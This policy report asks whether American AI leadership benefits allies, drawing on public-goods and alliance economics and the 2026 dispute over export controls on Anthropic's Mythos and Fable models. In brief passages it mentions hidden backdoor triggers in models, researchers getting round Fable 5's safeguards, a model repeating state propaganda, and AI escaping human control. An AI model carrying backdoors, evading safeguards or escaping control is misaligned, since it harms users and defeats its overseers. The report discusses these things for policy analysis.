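# Does one country's lead in AI benefit its allies? Shared protection from misuse and limits on digital authoritarianism

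## What the claim says and who makes it

Many officials, AI companies and policy institutes in the United States hold that American leadership in artificial intelligence also benefits America's allies. They usually argue that allies get access to the best systems, protection from accidents and from people who misuse AI, and a world where fewer governments buy tools for watching and silencing their own citizens. In this report, a country has leadership, or a lead, when its firms have the most capable AI models and usually the most computing power. Lead time is how long rivals need to catch up. An ally is a state with a defence treaty or a comparable standing partnership with the leader, as Japan and the United Kingdom have with the United States. Other countries that buy the leader's technology are partners.

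A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. American companies mostly sell access to their frontier models over the internet and can cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, so the developer cannot withdraw it. A lead in AI is supposed to help limit digital authoritarianism, which means both governments' use of digital technology to watch, censor or repress their populations and the spread of that practice abroad.

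In late 2026 American AI companies are months ahead of Chinese ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days such models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar figure and found the Chinese models far cheaper to use. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export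 controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) could widen the gap to up to nine months. Even nine months is not long, and any benefit that depends on allies having something their rivals lack has to reach them within that time.

### The chain behind the claim

The claim is that when one country gets ahead in AI, its government and firms can do things that nobody else can do yet, and they use or share those abilities in ways that protect allies from misuse and accidents. The leader's products and rules are also supposed to spread abroad and displace the tools of repression that governments would otherwise have bought.

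Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he treats it as proof that AI models now have strategic weight. A company whose model is very good at finding software flaws is equally far ahead whether it warns the makers of that software everywhere, warns only its own government, or keeps quiet.

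The last step also has a weakness. In his notes, *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, the commentator Richard North objects that repressive governments do not need the best AI. He argues that bad actors can do a great deal of harm with primitive systems, and that authoritarians are already good at controlling the airwaves and handsets in their own countries. If he is right, a lead in frontier AI takes little away from these governments unless the leading country's products replace the ones their police forces buy.

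### Three versions of the claim

People who make the claim often shift between three versions of it. In the automatic version, allies benefit whatever the leader intends. If an American laboratory finds a flaw in a widely used program and the program's makers fix it, every user is safer, whatever their country. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. In the policy version, allies benefit only if the leader decides to share, for example by selling them its models, letting their agencies test new systems early or helping pay for their data centres. In the comparative version, allies may get little from the leader and still be better off than if a rival led.

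The comparative version of the claim needs a stated alternative. In *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, Knight (2025), a former adviser at the US government's AI Safety Institute, compares US leadership with Chinese dominance. She points out that Chinese regulators require models made in China to protect the image of the Communist Party. Her example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that, when asked about human rights violations by the Chinese government, replied that everything the government does advances harmony. She also points out that a 2021 Chinese law gives the state access to company data that it considers relevant to national security, and she fears that developers will learn to hide code in a model that makes it misbehave when a user types a particular phrase.

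These worries are fair, but they concern the use of Chinese models, which a country can adopt no matter who leads in AI. Knight's own precedent shows this. Huawei equipment ended up in over 70 percent of 4G networks across sub-Saharan Africa because Beijing promoted it there. She also acknowledges that the most advanced AI will not win customers worldwide if it costs too much compared with an adequate open model.

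Chinese dominance is one of several alternatives to an American lead. Near-parity looks at least as likely, since the best Chinese models are a few months behind, and allies could then buy from either side and bargain with both. Another possibility is a group of democracies with strong laboratories of their own. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. An ally deciding whether to join American controls on chip exports is choosing between a longer and a shorter American lead, so a comparison with Chinese dominance is not much help to it.

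### How the claim developed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan American body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, made an early official statement of the claim in its 2021 final report. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the AI competition "also a values competition" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance at home and, increasingly, abroad. In the chapter on allies, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the commission warned that the United States "cannot compete" with the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals "if it acts alone". It wanted a coalition of allies to offer "concrete, competitive alternatives" to digital infrastructure made in China, supported by foreign aid, development finance and export controls, and it told Congress that this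 would take significant money. In this policy version of the claim, allies see little of the benefit unless Washington organises the effort and pays its share.

Imbrie and Fedasiuk, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed much the same programme in *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*. They wrote it soon after the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that began in 2020. They called American alliances a comparative advantage that could become "a wasting asset". Under their plan, allies would defend themselves together against digital authoritarianism (for instance by limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment), pool research, and set global norms for AI. In a CSET survey of more than a dozen allies and partners, 80 percent of officials said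 their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Imbrie and Fedasiuk also make the policy version of the claim. Like the NSCAI and later advocates, they write at least as much about how allies can strengthen America's position as about how allies benefit.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) turned the claim into an explicit bargain. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear, perhaps only temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. Military superiority would be the stick, and the carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Tegmark (2024) quotes this passage in *The Hopium Wars* in order to attack it. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the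 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which North considers a disappointment. Amodei therefore holds the policy version of the claim, but makes the benefits conditional on support for the coalition. He also holds the comparative version, writing that democracies need "the upper hand" to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians". Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a related case that the United States and its partners should prepare a "coalition defense" against hostile AI.

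The Trump administration took a harder tone in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan aims for "global dominance" and for the American people to flourish, and it treats allies mainly as customers. The administration wanted to turn the American lead in data centres, chips and models "into an enduring global alliance" by exporting American AI to allies, while keeping adversaries from free-riding. But the White House also spoke of a common victory, saying "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*.

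This is again the policy version of the claim, and the policy was new. The Biden administration had proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power in January 2025, and allies and partners reacted badly, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). The White House comes closer to the automatic version on its *AI Action Plan* website, predicting that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and security benefits", but that sentence mentions benefits only for the leading country. An expert at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the plan "all sticks, few carrots" in its approach to international partnerships.

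A commission convened by the Atlantic Council published its report, *US leadership in the age of AI*, in June 2026. One of its main findings is that "American strength scales with allies", and it urged Washington to build up its partners' ability to develop and govern AI. The executive summary says that robust American leadership in AI safety "will ensure that democratic values, rather than autocratic alternatives" define the global order, which is about as close as any of these advocates comes to the automatic version of the claim for allies. The chapter on allies is more careful. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) call for the United States to share the results of its model tests, write standards jointly with allies, and advertise its reliability instead of its superiority. They make the policy version of the claim and give the comparative version as the reason for it, warning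 that adversaries will "fill the vacuum" without American leadership on safety.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, describes the most detailed coalition. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, work together to track terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI, defend one another with AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Countries outside the coalition would not get the shared chips and are meant to be worse off for staying out. Amodei objects to treating AI as a matter of trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world, which is close to what the administration set out to do with its AI export programme. He and the administration, two of the claim's most prominent advocates, therefore disagree about what a leading country should do with its lead.

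His case also depends on how large the lead is. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. The measured gap in late 2026 is a small fraction of three years.

The advocates are also not fully independent of one another. Schmidt chaired the NSCAI and co-wrote the essay on coalition defence. Two of his co-authors, Cuéllar and Matheny, commented on drafts of Amodei's June 2026 essay, and Anthropic had a seat on the Atlantic Council commission alongside Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Firms that sell AI have an obvious interest in the conclusion that American AI protects the people who buy it. The conclusion may still be right, but agreement among these advocates is weak evidence for it.

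### Opposing views

One group of critics accepts most of the policy version but looks at it from the ally's side. A leader can withhold or charge for whatever it can share, so its lead gives it leverage over allies, and some people in Washington want to use that leverage. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, drew on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers and found three camps. One would keep the best AI within a small club of close allies, another would spread American AI as fast as possible, and the third would use exports as "a bargaining tool to extract geopolitical and technological concessions". Scott and Pan want America to lead, but they think other countries have good reason to fear that an all-American system would leave them dependent. They describe a European worry that Washington could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement. In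 the same month, Washington did cut off foreign access to American frontier models for a time.

Others doubt that being first matters very much. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. If influence comes from having others build on your systems, a higher-scoring American model does nothing for hospitals whose health ministry has chosen a free Chinese one. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (R Street Institute, 2025) combines this view with the comparative version. It predicts a "techno-authoritarian future" unless the United States changes course, and says the January 2025 U.S. chip rules added to the danger by putting many allies in a restricted second tier and pushing them away.

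In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, Jordan Ryan (2026) argues that the rules need to reach beyond such a coalition. He points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model's help would threaten people whatever side their government was on. Inspectors would need access to the places where the risk lies, including countries that no coalition of democracies would admit, and states are more likely to obey rules they helped write. His precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose inspection system included rivals as well as friends. Ryan admits that verification is hard in biology, where talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. His argument counts more against a closed coalition than against one country having a lead. A leading country could share its testing methods with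 a wider body, and Amodei himself hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition.

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the pursuit of a lead is itself the danger. He calls the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either succeeds. AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If the democracies race towards it, he argues, China will race too, both will cut corners on safety, and one of them will build a system that nobody can control. The winner's allies would then gain nothing. He wants each country to allow AI tools that meet national safety standards but hold back AGI until its makers can show that they can control it.

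Tegmark and Amodei agree that machines smarter than people could escape control. They disagree about whether the leader will solve that problem in time, and a long lead might give it that time. According to Winter-Levy, supporters of tight export controls argue that American companies or their regulators have room to act on safety while the companies are well ahead, and that a race among three, four or more powers would leave everyone less room to test. He also notes that the race between the United States and China is already giving both sides stronger reasons to cut corners.

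## When a leader's efforts benefit others: the theory of public goods

Whether an ally gains from another country's lead depends first on whether that country can keep the gains to itself. Economists have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly in defence and trade. Their answers help to distinguish benefits that reach allies automatically from those that depend on policy.

### Rivalry and excludability

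A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if the provider can stop people from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper led by Oxford researchers, gives an example of each combination. A cross-border oil reserve is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. Fish in the open ocean are rival, but nobody can easily keep other boats away. A satellite network is a club good, since many customers can use it at once and the operator can refuse any of them. A stable climate is a public good, meaning it is neither rival nor excludable.

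The benefits that advocates promise from American AI differ in the same way. A published software fix is a public good, since a hospital in Lyon can install it without leaving less for a hospital in Ohio, and its publisher has no practical way to stop either from using it. Access to a model that runs on its developer's servers is a club good, because the developer can serve dozens of countries and close any account. This access is only roughly non-rival, since computing power runs short when demand is high. AI chips are private goods. A diplomatic favour, such as an exemption from an export rule, is neither a public nor a club good, because Washington grants it to one government and it may be worth most when competitors do not have it.

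A benefit can also change category when somebody decides to share it. Knowledge of a software flaw is a club good while the finder tells only selected partners, and it becomes a public good when the fix comes out. The claim that allies benefit automatically is therefore well supported only for things the leader cannot withhold or has already published.

### Why a dominant state might pay for everyone

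The best-known argument that one strong country can benefit all the others comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973). Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* explains that he blamed the depth and length of the slump that began in 1929 on the absence of a dominant economy able and willing to look after the whole system. Such a country would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else was buying, lent abroad during the downturn and supplied money to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914, but Kindleberger wrote that in 1929 it was unable to and the United States was unwilling.

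Political scientists developed Kindleberger's argument into the theory of hegemonic stability, a hegemon being a state with far more power than the rest. In its public-goods form, the theory holds that a very large country benefits so much from a stable system that maintaining it is worthwhile even if no other country contributes. But a country may not recognize this interest. In Kindleberger's own history, the United States was rich enough to act in 1929 but did not see that it needed to. He also expected American willingness to weaken in later generations, and he found international institutions with real authority the most attractive alternative, though perhaps the least likely.

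Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out how much each country would pay for defence if it followed only its own interest. They treated NATO's deterrence as a public good for its members, since an army that already defends Germany and France protects Belgium at almost no extra cost. Each contributing country buys defence until one more unit is worth to it just what that unit costs. But the extra unit protects every member, so the alliance should keep buying until the unit's value to all members combined equals its cost. Governments that decide separately stop too early, and the alliance gets less defence than its members would together be willing to pay for.

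The larger members also pay more than their share. In Olson and Zeckhauser's example, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence on its own, and Little Atlantis would buy 4. If they form an alliance and change nothing, both enjoy 14 units, but neither thinks the last few are worth the money, so both cut back. Once Big Atlantis supplies 10, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought, so it pays nothing. In a more realistic version, free protection leaves the small country richer and it spends some of the saving on defence, but it still contributes less than its proportionate share.

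NATO's budgets in 1964 roughly fitted this prediction. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal spent 7.7 percent, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which was not a NATO war. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49. The pattern reversed for common pipelines and supply depots, where each member had agreed to pay a fixed percentage of any new spending. Smaller countries contributed a larger share of their income to these, with a correlation of −0.54. They had extra reasons to pay, since many of the facilities were on their soil, but Olson and Zeckhauser attributed the difference mainly to the cost-sharing rule and thought it was useless to lecture small allies about fairness.

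To take an example from AI, suppose a programme to find and repair flaws in common software costs 100 and is worth 150 to the leader and 40 to each of ten allies. The leader gains 50 even if it pays the full cost, so it runs the programme, and the allies together gain 400 without paying.

Now suppose the programme costs 200. It is still worth 550 in all, but the leader would lose 50 by paying alone, so it will not go ahead unless the allies contribute at least 50. That is only 5 each for something worth 40 to each of them, but every ally would rather let the other nine pay. No ally would cover the 50 alone, because it would gain only 40. Two allies could pay 25 each and both be 15 better off, while the other eight paid nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser propose fixing the shares in advance. If everyone pays in proportion to the benefit, the leader pays about 55 and each ally about 15, and all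 gain.

### When the leader can shut allies out

In these cases the allies benefit because the leader cannot exclude them. If it can exclude those who do not pay, it can charge for the benefit. Each ally will pay up to 40 for a programme worth 40 to it, so a leader that charges the full amount collects 400 from the ten allies and leaves them with no net gain.

| Programme | Leader's net gain | Ten allies' net gain |
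|---|---|---|
| Costs 100, leader pays alone | 50 | 400 |
| Costs 200, allies offer nothing (not run) | 0 | 0 |
| Costs 200, each ally pays 5 | 0 | 350 |
| Costs 200, all pay in proportion to benefit | 95 | 255 |
| Costs 100, leader excludes non-payers and charges 40 | 450 | 0 |
| Costs 200, leader excludes non-payers and charges 40 | 350 | 0 |

Exclusion's one real advantage is that it gets the more expensive programme funded, but it also lets the leader take the whole surplus. If the leader bars an ally for political reasons, the ally loses 40 and the leader saves almost nothing, because serving one more user of a non-rival good costs almost nothing.

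Free alternatives limit what the leader can charge. If the leader's model is worth 40 to an ally, and a free model that does three-quarters of the job is worth 30, the ally will pay at most 10 for the leader's. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about American policy, arguing that the leverage will last only while the capability gap is large enough to make American access valuable and allies find the terms of dependence credible. Allies can also compensate the leader with policy concessions, which Olson and Zeckhauser noted are one way for a country to carry part of its burden in an alliance.

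They also thought that a large ally's threats to exclude the others were mostly not credible, because a treaty binds the large country to defend the small one, and the common enemy gets stronger if the small one falls. The large country also values its own contribution so highly that it would hurt itself by withdrawing it. Little of this applies to hosted AI models. A government can order a company to cut off foreign customers for a few weeks and then restore them, without exposing an ally to invasion in the meantime. The leader does lose sales and trust. After the US government forced Anthropic to cut off one of its most advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies could conclude that they should not build their future on American AI.

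*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how this kind of power arises. Networks that carry money, goods or information tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. Each hub is under some government's legal authority. If that government has the right domestic laws and agencies, it can order the hub to hand over what it learns about its users (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or to cut somebody off (their "chokepoint effect"). Nobody has to design the network for coercion. Companies and states join it because it is efficient, and by the time they realise they depend on it, leaving is expensive.

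They tested the idea on two networks. In the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. The same superpower was involved both times, so size alone does not explain the difference. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, sums up the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

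Frontier AI looks more like the banking system than like the internet of 2019, except that Washington does not need its allies' agreement to cut off access. A few American companies run the models, and foreign customers send their questions and documents to those companies' servers. Export-control law lets Washington order them to stop serving those customers. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models at the end of June 2026, but according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), it can withdraw access again.

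Farrell and Newman were arguing against the more hopeful view of international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that global networks have several hubs, that dependence runs in both directions, and that gaps in the network fill in over time. AI gives this view some support. Once a ministry has its own copy of an open-weight model, there is no hub for Beijing or Washington to control. But a country that relies on the best American models lacks this protection.

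### Cooperation without a dominant state

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory fails to distinguish between a benevolent hegemon, which provides the benefits itself and lets other states share them, and a coercive one, which makes those states contribute. He argued that both versions of the theory assume that the benefits are public goods and that the states concerned cannot organise themselves to provide them.

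The theory applies only to benefits that are public goods. A good part of what advocates promise from AI falls outside it, because a leader can give hosted models, chips and early warnings about new capabilities to some countries and withhold them from others. The account of a benevolent leader fits published fixes and published research much better.

Snidal thought that the assumption about collective action was likely to fail as well. The ten allies in the example value the programme at 400 between them. If it cost 200, six of them could pay for it without the leader, at about 33 each, and each would still gain. This works only if the allies can do the job for the same cost. When only American laboratories have a model good enough to find the flaws, the allies cannot do it at any price until somebody else catches up. If the lead is only a matter of months, though, allies may lose more from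 failing to organise than from lacking the best model.

He also used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave the group better off and divide the gains more fairly. The worked example suggests how this might happen. A dominant leader that pays for a modest programme gives its allies no reason to organise, even if they would all prefer a bigger one. If the leader can no longer afford it, they have to discuss who pays for what, and they may agree on something larger. *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (Hovi and Rasch, 1986) found Snidal's defence of his conclusion ill-founded but supported the conclusion itself with a different model. An ally should therefore not assume that a longer American lead is always better for it than a world with several strong democratic developers, although neither result means that decline usually helps.

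### Best shots and weakest links

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so ten divisions from one country and five from another make fifteen. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. He called a good weakest-link if the smallest contribution determines how much everyone enjoys, and best-shot if the largest does. For example, if each owner on a low island builds the dike along one stretch of coast, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. The search for a cure is a best-shot good because one success is enough.

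If five countries contribute 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, everyone enjoys 26 under the summed rule, 10 under the best-shot rule and 1 under the weakest-link rule. If the leader doubles its effort to 20, the sum rises to 36 and the best shot to 20, but the weakest link is still 1. The leader would do far more for a weakest-link good by helping the others. If it spent 8 of its extra 10 on bringing the bottom three countries up to 6 each, the weakest link would rise from 1 to 6.

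Finding a software flaw is a best-shot task. Once the most capable model has found the flaw and someone has reported it, finding it again adds nothing. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its Mythos model with selected organisations, relies on this. Patching is closer to a weakest-link task, because attackers can enter a shared network through the one machine that nobody updated. Halting the spread of dangerous tools is almost purely a weakest-link task. If four laboratories carefully guard models that could help somebody make a pathogen and a fifth publishes the parameters of an equally capable one, the other four's precautions then do little to prevent misuse. Restricting sales of surveillance technology can also be a weakest-link task, if a police force that one seller turns away can buy from another.

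A lead should therefore help allies most with discoveries, if the leader publishes them, and least with tasks that depend on the least careful party. Even a published discovery helps allies only until someone else would have made and shared it. If a rival laboratory would have found and reported the same flaw three months later, allies gain three months of safety, a real benefit but a smaller one than advocates sometimes imply.

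Hirshleifer's own result complicates this prediction. He found that voluntary contributions fall short by more for best-shot goods than for summed ones, and by less for weakest-link goods. Everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to act when only the largest effort counts, but when the smallest effort counts, each party knows that slacking will hurt the whole group, itself included. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which the participants chose in turn. People free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, which strongly confirmed his result.

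Extra capability in one country achieves most where the outcome depends on the single best effort, but the country may still use too little of it on everyone's behalf, just as the leader in the worked example funds the programme at 100 and drops it at 200. The encouraging result for weakest links assumes that the careless party suffers along with everyone else, like an owner whose own land floods when he neglects the dike. But a company that releases a risky model may gain customers and prestige from it while other people bear most of the harm, so its incentives are much worse than those of Hirshleifer's contributors.

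### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues apply these categories to AI safety, by which they mean measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm. They class breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove that software behaves correctly, as best-shot goods. They class basic safety rules and monitoring as weakest-link goods because these are needed wherever anyone develops or uses AI. Common assessment standards, they say, need cumulative work from many countries.

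Blomquist and colleagues usefully distinguish AI safety from the tools that produce it. Everyone benefits when AI systems do not cause disasters, and nobody can be excluded from that benefit. But producing safety takes computing power, specialists and sometimes access to advanced models, all of which their owners can withhold. A leader can therefore provide a public good using tools that it keeps to itself. Blomquist and colleagues borrow Olson's term "privileged group" for states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do, and they think great powers might behave this way on AI safety. They add that uncoordinated decisions by these powers can also fuel a race and undo part of the benefit. Economists study this danger with models of technology races.

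Sharing the tools is hard because some safety work also makes AI systems more powerful, a problem the paper calls the "safety-capability paradox". Understanding what happens inside a model can help people supervise it, but it can also help them build a stronger one. The same is true of making models more reliable and of finding ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. A government that worries about a rival will hesitate to publish such research. Other safety work is easier to separate from gains in capability, and the paper lists testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents and shutdown mechanisms. If the distinction holds, allies can expect a leader to share its tests more readily than its research on controlling models.

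The authors also see drawbacks in calling safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build frontier models may feel less responsible for it. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules written elsewhere will slow their development, as many feared about limits on carbon emissions. Companies that expect to have to give away their safety research may do less of it. One possible way around the rivalry between great powers is for capable countries outside it to take the initiative on safety, but the authors note that the states with the most advanced AI are also the ones competing with each other.

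### Trading benefits for safety

Some proposals would offer countries club goods in exchange for contributing to public ones. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, is one of the more detailed. It takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the programme that Amodei later invoked. Amodei wanted countries to support a coalition's strategy for promoting democracy, whereas O'Keefe asks them to accept safety rules and would open membership to most states that do.

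Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, starting with tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would work together to keep states outside the agreement from building or obtaining high-risk systems, through security requirements for model parameters and export controls on chips and cloud computing. These commitments depend on one another because shared benefits compensate countries for regulating, while the controls keep outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and models.

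In terms of the worked example, the leader uses its power to exclude to get countries that would otherwise be weak links to take care, instead of using it to make money. The bargain could work for both sides, but only if the leader is generous. O'Keefe accepts that benefit-sharing under earlier arrangements such as the International Atomic Energy Agency disappointed many poorer countries, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He wants the recipients to say what they need. The options include subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for a country's own use, training for local institutions and cash.

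It is hard to choose benefits that help a country but that it can't keep after leaving the agreement. O'Keefe worries that a state could receive chips or model parameters, then abandon the agreement and keep them. Hosted access avoids this problem because the provider can end it, but the provider can also end it for a member that has kept every promise, for example during a dispute about tariffs. The benefits that best protect the agreement against defection are therefore the least secure for loyal members. O'Keefe partly addresses this by suggesting formal procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" in export controls. Allies also have some bargaining power, because Washington cannot run the controls without the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese parts of the chip supply chain. By his count, the United States and its democratic allies together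 contribute more than 90 percent of that chain's value.

He leaves several practical problems open. Nobody yet knows how to check what a country is doing with its chips at an acceptable cost, and governments may go easy on their own leading companies or on AI they build for themselves. Funding is also uncertain, as it was for past arms control bodies, although it would help if each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, as NATO members did for its pipelines. Finally, expulsion is a serious penalty only while a country has nowhere else to buy chips. China is trying to build a chip industry independent of America and its allies, and if it succeeds, states that want advanced AI without the safety rules will have another supplier.

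## Allies' access to the most capable American models

Advocates of American leadership in AI promise allies access to the best systems. The events of 2026 tested that promise, because Anthropic built a model that it thought too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic mostly decided who could use the model until June, and the US government made many of those decisions afterward.

### Who got Mythos first

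Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. Techzine counted more than forty organisations in the launch coalition, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, all of which could use the model only for defence. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, most of the first users were American companies, banks and government agencies, but Anthropic also let the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examine the model. UK AISI is a state body that tests frontier models for risks.

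American organizations were not guaranteed access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 21 April CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian US government networks, still had no access and the Treasury was negotiating for it. Anthropic then planned to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

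European officials began asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments had learned that Mythos could find flaws in systems used by European banks and utilities, but no EU institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model before Anthropic did, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would then ensure it got access to Mythos if needed.

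Anthropic met Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA a place in Glasswing that weekend, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The next day Anthropic said it would add 150 organisations in about 15 countries, according to CPO Magazine. But ENISA did not yet have a working account. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were also still discussing how much of the EU's systems an American company could see when European bodies used the model.

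### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence.

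Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the US government directive, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched off both models for every customer worldwide. Its older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken the Amazon findings seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export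 control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow findings, no frontier developer could release anything new. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law.

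Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot fully settle the dispute. If Anthropic's tests are right, though, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny China this particular ability. The government's broader worry is stronger, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and a more complete way round the safeguards would have given ordinary subscribers abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. But that danger does not depend on the subscriber's nationality. Lutnick based the restriction on nationality because he was using export-control law, which is about foreigners.

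### The legal basis, and why the order hit everyone

Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, such as chips or source code, but they also cover "deemed exports." If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as sending the technology to France.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.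 The department does this privately, in "is-informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cover every foreigner in the world.

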